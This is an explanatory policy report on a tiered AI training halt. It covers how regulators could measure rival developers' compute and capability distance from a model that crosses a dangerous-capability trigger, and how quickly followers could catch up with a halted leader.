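# Tiered verification of an AI training halt: strict checks on the developer that crossed a capability trigger, lighter checks on those close behind

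## Halting one developer, halting all, and the design in between

A tiered training halt is a proposed rule for slowing the most advanced AI work. When one company's model shows an ability that regulators decided beforehand to treat as dangerous, that company must stop building stronger models, and inspectors check it closely. Its nearest competitors may continue under lighter checks until one of them comes near the same ability, and then the halt is extended. This design falls between two simpler ones, halting only the company that got there first and halting every company at once, and the case for it is based mostly on their problems.

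In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They wanted a way to slow development because every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, but he gave no timetable, limit on computation or common measure, according to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits common to all developers,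 with his chief executive's backing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Eight days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation while calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though that could change when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027.

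### Training runs, triggers and halts

Developers train an AI model with software that feeds it huge amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted, and it ties up thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetical steps the chips carry out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

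More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can find and count chips, so proposed AI rules often set thresholds in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international rules and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation.

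A capability trigger is a measured ability that, once a model shows it, obliges the developer to stop. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided, or doing the work of an AI research team. This avoids the guess about scale but makes the halt depend on the quality of the test. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a question can shift a model's results noticeably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology doesn't show that it can help an amateur make a weapon. He would start from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to stop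 a company, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and design tests to provide it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Righetti's kind of trigger would go off rarely but convincingly, whereas under Miotti and Wasil's rule a developer that could not prove its model safe would already have to stop.

A halt is a required stop to training or improving models beyond a stated level, and the word "improving" matters. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, Lifland (2026) argues that a regulator who only delays training runs leaves researchers free to keep inventing better methods. He calls the stock of unused methods a "software overhang". It could produce a sudden jump in capability when the runs resume, and in the meantime other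 developers could steal or otherwise learn the methods.

Verifying a halt means showing that the developer is keeping it, while enforcing it means making the developer keep it or ensuring that cheating would leave it worse off. For example, an inspector might verify a halt by comparing a data centre's records with its power use, and a government might enforce it by blocking the company's next delivery of chips. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) class chip tracking, interviews and whistleblowers as verification, and sanctions, visa bans and, at the extreme, disruption of a forbidden project as enforcement. Lifland divides verification further, into confirming that the chips auditors can see are doing what the company claims and confirming that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. Ruling out hidden chips is harder because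 it means proving a negative.

### Halting only the developer that crossed

The simplest response to a trigger is to halt only the developer that set it off. Inspectors then have just one company's data centres, staff and records to check, and a single government can usually give the order. Even this halt takes more than site visits to verify. It might also bar the company from using its newest model for research, and Lifland points out that auditors of such a rule would have to make sure the company was not doing the same research with a competitor's publicly available model.

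Halting one developer doesn't stop its rivals from training, and sooner or later one of them will build a model with the same ability, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei, in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making models behave as their makers intend). Six months is well short of that, and the estimate assumes that the whole country pauses, rather than one company.

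Anthropic has provided a small example of a voluntary delay, which does not bind its competitors. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January while continuing smaller-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Halting only the developer that crossed the trigger would also be unfair to cautious developers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A company that tests its models thoroughly is more likely to discover a trigger capability than one that barely tests, so halting only the company that discovers it would penalize thorough testing.

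### Halting everyone

A universal halt stops all developers at once, so no rival can overtake a halted one. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit the largest training runs everywhere, potentially for decades, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In their view, a halt without global coverage would fail for the same reason as a national pause, but later. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

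Halting all developers would require worldwide inspection. Governments would have to find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and then monitor them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored sites. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover equipment that a university department or a mid-sized firm might own. Scher and colleagues concede other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI that would otherwise be built, leaks of secrets through inspections and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will does not yet exist. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar nevertheless have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI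 Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI brings great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Better inspection could address only the worry about authoritarian states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in December, reads that worry as being about a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that covered every relevant party. If Amodei's real objection is to unequal halts, verification is the main obstacle, and a design that needs less of it has a better chance. If he objects to losing the benefits, the appeal of halting only the developers at the very front is that everyone else keeps working.

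### The tiered halt, step by step

The example below uses made-up numbers and involves four developers and a regulator with authority over all of them. Compute distance here means the computation used for the triggering model divided by the computation used for another developer's largest run.

| Developer | Largest training run | Compute distance | Position after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | Halt, strict checks |
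| B | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 | Watch list, light checks |
| C | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 | Watch list, light checks |
| D | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | No new duties |

In March, outside evaluators find that A's newest model can run an AI research project for several weeks without help, which is the trigger. The regulator orders A to stop training or improving models past that level. Inspectors take an inventory of A's chips, check what each cluster is doing and stay on site.

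The same week, the regulator puts every developer within a distance of ten on a watch list, which includes B and C. Both may train, sell and hire as before, but they must declare their chips, give notice of large runs and let evaluators give each new model the trigger test.

In September B gives notice of a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cut its distance to about 1.7. The regulator has set an approach line at a distance of two, so before the run starts, inspectors begin applying the same strict checks to B as to A. If the evidence suggests that the planned model would have the trigger ability, B has to stop as well. C stays on the watch list, and D will join it on reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. A and B may resume when the regulator accepts that their safeguards match what their models can do.

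If only A had been halted, B could have overtaken it with no one watching. A universal halt would have stopped C and D too, and inspectors would have had to work at full strength everywhere from the first day. The tiered version avoids both problems, but it requires work that the table doesn't show. Somebody had to know D's figure in order to leave D alone, and a developer with undeclared compute (chips that it has not reported) would not appear in the table at all. Lifland's best guess is that nearly every pacing proposal requires auditors to verify a company's stock of chips as well as their use, and this one is probably no exception. The regulator must also act quickly. If B could get from a distance of 2.5 to the trigger before the regulator could read a notice and send inspectors, the regulator would learn from the watch list only after B had arrived.

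### The nearest published proposals

The MIRI draft also uses tiers, but they sort training runs by size. Authorities would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. These thresholds are the same for every developer and don't depend on test results. All four developers in the example would have to give up runs on their present scale at once.

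Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a halt depends on evidence. Developers above a set amount of training compute would face audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is close to how the tiered design treats A. But the audits cover only the developer's own models and practices, so under this outline B could proceed after a satisfactory audit, however close it was to A. Several schemes in their review add higher tiers. In some, only a joint international laboratory may build models above a second threshold, and one scheme prohibits everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These limits also apply to the model, regardless of how close one developer is to another.

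Lifland describes a spectrum from unconditional to conditional pacing. Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout, for example a 10% cap on the share of computing power used for AI research and development. Conditional pacing applies only while some condition holds, such as a risk assessment or a capability threshold, so it may slow one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next. The tiered halt is towards the conditional end and adds a link between companies, because one company's test result changes what another has to report.

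Amodei's fifth principle is the industry proposal closest to halting a single developer. According to Mynavi News, authorities could block training or deployment when a model reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard. The principles cover companies at or near the frontier, a group that resembles A plus its watch list, except that every company in it has the same duties. It is unclear whether such powers would have real force; thezvi supports compulsory testing and auditing but doubts that either would.

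Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would stop at an agreed level until the tools for understanding and monitoring models reached a concrete milestone, so B could catch up with A but not pass it. The plan would need no watch list if every developer kept the promise and their measurements were comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the measurements are not comparable. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a small unit of text), and Anthropic's models score lower on it partly because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Pachocki's essay also announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force, as Exame notes in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

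Fist and colleagues favour a milder approach, in which the government would give a company incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work once it exceeded a threshold for automated AI research. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

Existing law is further from this design. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk". According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A regulator could use such reports to keep a watch list. But none of the laws, bills and drafts described here makes one developer's duties depend on how close it is to another that has crossed a capability trigger.

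## Measuring how far a developer is from the trigger

To draw up a watch list, a regulator needs to measure how close each developer is to the one that crossed the trigger. The simplest way is to compare the sizes of their training runs. Suppose the triggering model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly the figure that the research organisation Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, and a rival's largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute distance is then a factor of 5, or about 0.7 in the powers of ten that researchers often use for such ratios.

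The ratio is more useful when converted into time. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a rival whose largest run used a fifth of the compute of the triggering run would match it in 12 months if it kept to the trend. But the rival may already own enough chips to do it sooner, or have better algorithms than the halted developer had. A regulator could therefore measure the largest run a developer has completed, the largest run its chips could complete in a given time, or its effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better methods. The same company can look a year away on one measure and a few months away on another.

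### The largest run a developer has completed

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that regulators like to count training computation because every developer needs it and officials can estimate it before a run and check it afterwards. MIRI set the limits in its draft treaty in FLOP because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. In a tiered halt, the trigger already tests capability, so the FLOP count is needed only to identify which other developers are close to it.

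Even so, officials have to count every developer's compute the same way, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. They leave out earlier test runs and all post-training, the later refinement of the model through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Suppose the triggering developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, while the rival used 10²⁶ on pretraining and the same again on reinforcement learning. The rival's distance is 5 if officials count only its pretraining and 2.5 if they count both.

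Many developers don't publish these figures. Epoch AI looked for undisclosed runs above 10²⁵ FLOP by reviewing recent models from companies known to own enough hardware, then searching public test results for scores that matched those of models known to be that large. This method can find a large model after its release, but not one that a company uses only internally. A watch list would therefore need developers to declare their runs.

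### The largest run its chips could complete

A completed run reflects what a developer chose to spend at the time, and it may have bought many more chips since. The alternative is to calculate what those chips could do:

possible run = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose the rival has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. Chips in a large run often wait for data from memory or from other chips, so assume they achieve 35% of their peak, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total. At that rate, the whole triggering run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days. The rival could therefore match the triggering run in five and a half months with its current chips and algorithms, although its past runs suggested it would take a year.

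These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 35% of peak speed, the low figures give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 5 × 10²⁶. Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but even for this well-studied run, outside estimates span almost the whole gap between the two developers in the example.

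Newer sites are far larger. The biggest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and on the same assumptions it could finish the triggering run in 11 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) predicted in December 2025 that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs every month by the end of 2027. A company with a site like that could be very close to the trigger even if its largest run so far was modest.

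The time needed to reach a compute limit depends heavily on the share of peak speed at which the chips run. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most its treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if every chip ran at full speed throughout. At 35% of peak speed, they would need more than five and a half years.

The regulator also has to choose the period. The rival's chips could do 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a distance of 1.8. In 180 days they could do 5.4 × 10²⁶ and in nine months 8.3 × 10²⁶, for distances of 0.9 and 0.6. A distance below 1 means the developer has enough hardware to repeat the triggering run within the period. Nine months is a reasonable upper limit, since Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than that. A regulator that inspects every quarter could use 90 days, because it would inspect again before a longer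 run finished.

Hardware can also make a company look more dangerous than it is. A cloud provider may own 100,000 chips but rent them all to customers and have no team able to train a frontier model. A developer with such a team, however, can redirect chips from other work. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. Inspectors would have to ask how many chips a developer could move to one run, and how quickly.

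In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying rules to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They argue that rules based on a single model's properties go out of date quickly. Their test would cover a rich company before it attempted a record training run, but it compares each company with a fixed sum rather than with a competitor.

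### Effective compute and the time to close the gap

Researchers use effective compute to account for better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If the rival's methods are twice as efficient as the triggering model's, its run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶ and its distance falls from 5 to 2.5. Its 100,000 chips would need about 83 days to match the triggering model, instead of 165.

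Efficiency keeps improving while the halt lasts. If a developer's training runs grow by a factor *g* each year and its efficiency by a factor *a*, its effective compute grows by *g* × *a*. The time in years to close a distance *d* is then

time = ln(*d*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table below applies this to a distance of 5, with runs that grow fivefold a year. The 3x figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and 6x from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The two highest come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written by the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty.

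| Yearly gain in efficiency | Origin of the estimate | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to close a distance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumption | 5x | 12 |
| 3x | 2024 study led by Ho | 15x | 7.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 30x | 5.7 |
| 16x | Scher, median | 80x | 4.4 |
| 60x | Scher, weighted average | 300x | 3.4 |

The highest efficiency estimate is twenty times the lowest, but the resulting number of months differs only by a factor of two, because the formula depends on logarithms. A regulator can therefore conclude that 12 months is too long without settling the dispute.

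The fivefold growth in runs is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a range of 4x to 6x for the past trend, and future growth may be slower. Part of the growth came from longer runs, which have lengthened by about 1.4x a year and, on Epoch AI's projection, will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. If the rival's runs grew at that rate and its methods did not improve, it would need 21 months. The formula also assumes steady growth, but a developer that already has the chips could cover the whole distance in one run.

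Even if the rival's runs were frozen at their present size (*g* = 1), efficiency gains alone would close the gap in about 18 months at 3x a year, 11 months at 6x, 7 months at 16x and 5 months at 60x.

### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The 3x figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and includes only progress in pretraining. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, which had become much more important by then. An estimate that leaves out post-training gains will probably be too low for today's developers.

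Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models to separate the benefit of more computation from the benefit of better methods. Within a family the data and algorithms stay the same, so the differences between models show how much capability extra computation adds. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods, which gave 6x a year. The result depends heavily on the family. The two older ones imply 4x to 5x a year and Llama 3.1 implies about 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. The estimate is also based on only twelve models, a small sample for such an important number.

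Scher used a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of ten tests, he found the least computation any model had needed to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median rate across the scores was 16x a year. An average using his own weights was 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x.

One score level pulls that average up, because the least computation used to reach it fell at a rate of about 30,000x a year. Grok 3 reached that level first with an enormous run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less computation. Scher accepts that nobody made algorithms ten times better in a week. When a critic objected that models like Grok 3 drove the result, he removed it and the largest version of Llama 3.1 and still got a median of 16x, while the weighted average fell to 44x. The median therefore looks like the safer figure.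 The critic still doubted the method but forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year, which isn't far from the median.

The researchers are also trying to measure different things. Scher distinguishes frontier progress, where developers need better methods to go beyond any existing model, from catch-up, where they reach a known level of capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained this way, while Scher kept them in. Scher's choice is better for a watch list, because a regulator wants to know when a rival will reach the trigger by any route.

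Some methods also help large runs more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such methods. If so, a rival that could not enlarge its runs would improve more slowly than the formula predicts, and freezing the size of its runs would delay it longer than the figures above suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nobody has confirmed that the pattern continues in runs hundreds of millions of times larger.

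*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes three other estimates between 3x and 4x a year, including a guess of about 4x from Amodei. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x, and says this guess might change from day to day. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with a range of 2x to 200x. If a developer is at a distance of 5 and its runs grow fivefold a year, the widest of these ranges implies that it would reach the trigger in about 3 to 8 months. A careful regulator would plan for the short end, since assuming too short a time would only lead to some unnecessary inspections.

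### Cases where the ratio misleads

GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the rule that better models need bigger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Larger models were not always better before GPT-5 either. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

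Suppose a model like GPT-5 sets off the trigger, and a rival has already completed a larger training run, like the one behind GPT-4.5. The rival's distance is below 1 even though its model lacks the ability. The rival may need only the right post-training to gain it, so strict checks would be reasonable. An automatic halt would not be, because the evidence shows only that the rival has enough compute.

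Post-training can also close a seemingly safe gap without another pretraining run. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. In the example, one fivefold method would take the rival from a distance of 5 to an effective distance of 1. This might use the chips only briefly, so an inspector who watched only for large runs could miss it.

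A developer can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Two models with identical training runs can then perform very differently. The regulator would have to set how much run-time computation evaluators may use in the trigger test, and apply the same limit to everyone on the watch list. Otherwise a developer could pass or fail depending on how much computation the evaluators used. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, propose capping both training computation, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and run-time computation, at 10²⁰ operations per second.

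Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, causes the largest errors. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. The usual count includes only the training run of the smaller "student" model, which makes the student seem very efficient. Keep the Future Human would add the original model's training compute to the student's. If the rival spent 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a student of a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the rival's distance would be 25 by the usual count and just under 1 with both models included.

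That correction can overstate how close a developer is to the trigger. A small company that trained a weak chatbot on answers from the triggering model would be credited with all 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that model's computation and appear to have reached the trigger. It makes sense to count the teacher's computation when deciding whether to test a student model, but the test result should then decide how closely officials watch the company.

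### Fixed limits and limits that move

A fixed FLOP limit lets companies tell in advance whether a rule applies, but its effect changes every year. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Better training methods also let developers achieve more within the limit. If efficiency improves 6x a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

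Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using broad capability tests to decide when regulators should revise a fixed compute limit. If a model reaches a given level with less computation than the previous best, officials would adjust the limit, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This would work for a watch list too, if officials could make the change within weeks.

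The other option is to set the limit relative to another run. Before anyone has crossed the trigger, the largest run so far is the natural reference. Once there is a triggering model, officials should measure from that model's run and keep it as the reference, even if someone later completes a larger run. Suppose another watched developer completes a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with inefficient methods, and its model turns out not to have the trigger ability. If officials measured from the largest run, the original rival would move from a distance of 5 to 20 and drop off a list that ends at 10, although nothing about it had changed.

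They must still allow for better methods. If efficiency improves 6x in the first year of the halt, matching the triggering model will take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. The rival has already completed a larger run, so it could reach the trigger by repeating that run with current methods, even though its raw distance is still 5.

### Measuring capability instead

Many of these problems arise because computation is only an input. A regulator could instead compare what the models can do. The best-developed tool for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, developed the method with this equation:

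score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The number α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these values at once to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

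Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rival 7 points behind the triggering model is about six months behind on the current trend. The index scores models on their results, so it works for GPT-5 and doesn't require knowing how much computation either company used or whether either learned from another company's model.

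The points have no natural meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with the time horizon, which METR, a group that tests AI models, uses to express ability as the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI gives up that kind of interpretation to combine more benchmarks. *General capability*, an essay critical of such measures, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. Scores can also shift when new results arrive, even for models nobody has retested. A legal duty that began at exactly 7 points could therefore apply to a company one month and not the next.

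A general score may also miss the ability that matters. If the trigger is the ability to break into computer networks, a specialised model could be close to it despite a low overall score. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, so the index tracks most skills well but not all of them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for areas such as mathematics and cyber. On the cyber version, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models. That version would be a better basis for a watch list if the trigger is a cyber capability.

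Developers can also train for the tests, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates some scores. Under a tiered halt, developers would instead be tempted to score low, since a low score would keep them under light checks. Evaluators would need access to the model itself and enough time to get its best performance.

The index also requires a finished model with results on at least four benchmarks, so it can't show that a rival has just started a run large enough to reach the trigger. A count of the rival's chips can show in advance that such a run is possible. It makes sense to use hardware and declared runs to decide which developers to watch, and test results to correct the estimate of each one's distance from the trigger. When the measures disagree, officials should act on the shortest distance until they find out why.

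Even with good data, test scores are slow to show that a developer has sped up. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method took two to three months to detect it. When they simulated steady progress, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. At the faster efficiency rates, the rival in the example would close its gap in three and a half to four and a half months, so more than half of the warning time could pass before the index showed anything unusual.

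## How fast a trailing developer catches up with a halted one

A follower may improve more slowly after the leader halts, because part of its progress comes from the leader. The follower's researchers read the leader's papers, hire its former staff and train their own models on its products' answers. After the halt, they can still copy whatever they haven't copied yet, but the leader produces nothing new for them to copy. The catch-up times worked out so far assume that the follower keeps improving at its usual rate.

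A regulator has to distinguish the raw lead from the catch-up time. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level if the leader stays there. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. A tiered halt depends on the catch-up time, but published estimates usually give the raw lead, because the catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute and talent.

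### From raw lead to catch-up time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a formula that links the two. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits the follower's monthly progress into own research and diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Own research closes the same amount of the gap every month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader has halted and the gap is *G*, the follower closes it at a monthly rate of

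*a* + δ × *G*

This rate falls as the gap shrinks. Starting from a gap of *G*₀ at the halt, the gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero. Setting it to zero and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

*T** = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

The number *u* compares what the follower was getting from the leader when the halt began with what it was achieving by itself.

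Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, so it gains one month of progress every month. If 80% of that progress comes from the leader through diffusion and 20% from the follower's own research, δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and *u* is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The catch-up time is ln(5)/0.13, or 12 months, twice the raw lead. The table shows the gap over that year, measured in months of the leader's progress before the halt.

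| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

After six months, the follower still has almost a third of the gap to close, even though, based on the raw lead, it should have caught up by then.

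The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, so it depends only on the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. If the leader is six months ahead, a follower that learns nothing from it catches up in six months. A follower that gets half its progress from the leader needs a little over eight months, and one that gets nine-tenths needs more than 15.

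The 80% is Gan's inference from two unmeasured figures in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months and says China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked out what share of China's progress would have to come from diffusion for the lead and the catch-up time to be consistent. With the catch-up time held at a year, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. The year is a judgement reached in about a week of brainstorming, and the post gives no calculation for it. If the true figure were nine months, a six-month lead would imply 58% instead of 80%.

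The same equation covers a leader that slows down without stopping. In the example, the follower's own research advances at a fifth of the leader's former pace, so a leader that continued at a fifth of that pace or faster would never lose its lead, though it would still lose most of its safety margin. At two-fifths of its former pace, its lead would shrink towards a month and a half, and the follower's catch-up time towards five months. The amount of research a halted developer may continue therefore affects how long its rivals need to catch up.

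### More chips, less time

The simple formula keeps the follower's research speed constant. Gan's fuller model starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering. In this model, compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up as models improve. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a developer's research capacity doubles every year. The follower again starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, with 81% of its initial progress coming from the leader.

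Suppose both sides stop training but keep buying chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumes training has more chips to use. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. In a tiered halt, this applies to a watched developer once it has to stop too. Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter it from cheating.

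All the followers in the table of Gan's results are six months behind the leader when the pause begins. Those that depend less on the leader start with shorter catch-up times.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from the leader | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% of progress from the leader | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
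| No help from the leader, half its compute | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No help from the leader, equal compute | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months without help because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

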